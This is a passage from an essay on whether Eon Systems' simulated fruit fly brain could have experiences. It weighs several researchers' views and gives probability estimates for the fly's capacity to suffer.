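Andregg's reason supports only the least demanding meaning. The virtual fly responds to sugar, but a smoke alarm responds to smoke, and few people think it smells anything. Even by this standard, it is generous to say that the fly can see, because Eon Systems admits that activity in the fly's visual system has little influence on its behaviour. Visual activity might be felt without affecting behaviour, but then the fly's behaviour can't be evidence that it feels anything when it sees.

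Mineault's denial is easy to defend if it refers to self-awareness. But he also rejects the idea that anyone has built a torture chamber for flies, which suggests he is denying that the simulated flies feel anything. Being certain of that would require a theory that rules out such feeling, such as the view that experience requires living tissue. Without such a theory, the best argument is that the model leaves out so much. It has little or no hormones, hunger or learning, and most of its neurons are silent unless software stimulates them. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* also raises the question of whether Eon's fly showed the activity patterns known from real flies.

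The disagreement is clearer when split into three chances: that a living fly has experiences, that a perfect computer copy would keep them, and that this particular model is good enough to do so. Someone who put these at 50%, 50% and 2% would give the virtual fly a 0.5% chance of feeling anything, while someone who put them at 90%, 90% and 50% would give it about 40%. Most of the difference comes from the last figure, and the evidence from the fly models favours a low one.

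Birch told The Verge that nobody should ever say "uploaded animal", because a project like Eon's aims to emulate only the brain, not the rest of the animal. This is a reason to describe the fly more carefully, but it doesn't settle whether an emulated brain could feel. Tom McClelland, another philosopher, told The Verge that Eon had at best uploaded some of the fly's mind.

Webb thinks the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient but is uneasy about how casually people use it. Webb doesn't want the experiments to stop, and points out that scientists have bred and killed countless real flies. The worry is that people who get used to treating a copied fly as a toy may find it harder to take a copied cat seriously.

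This is a better reason for restraint than the fly's own interests, at least for now. But a 0.5% chance of suffering could matter if people simulated the same fly millions of times, and some precautions take almost no effort. For example, anyone who only wants to watch a fly play *Doom* could leave out the simulated punishment.
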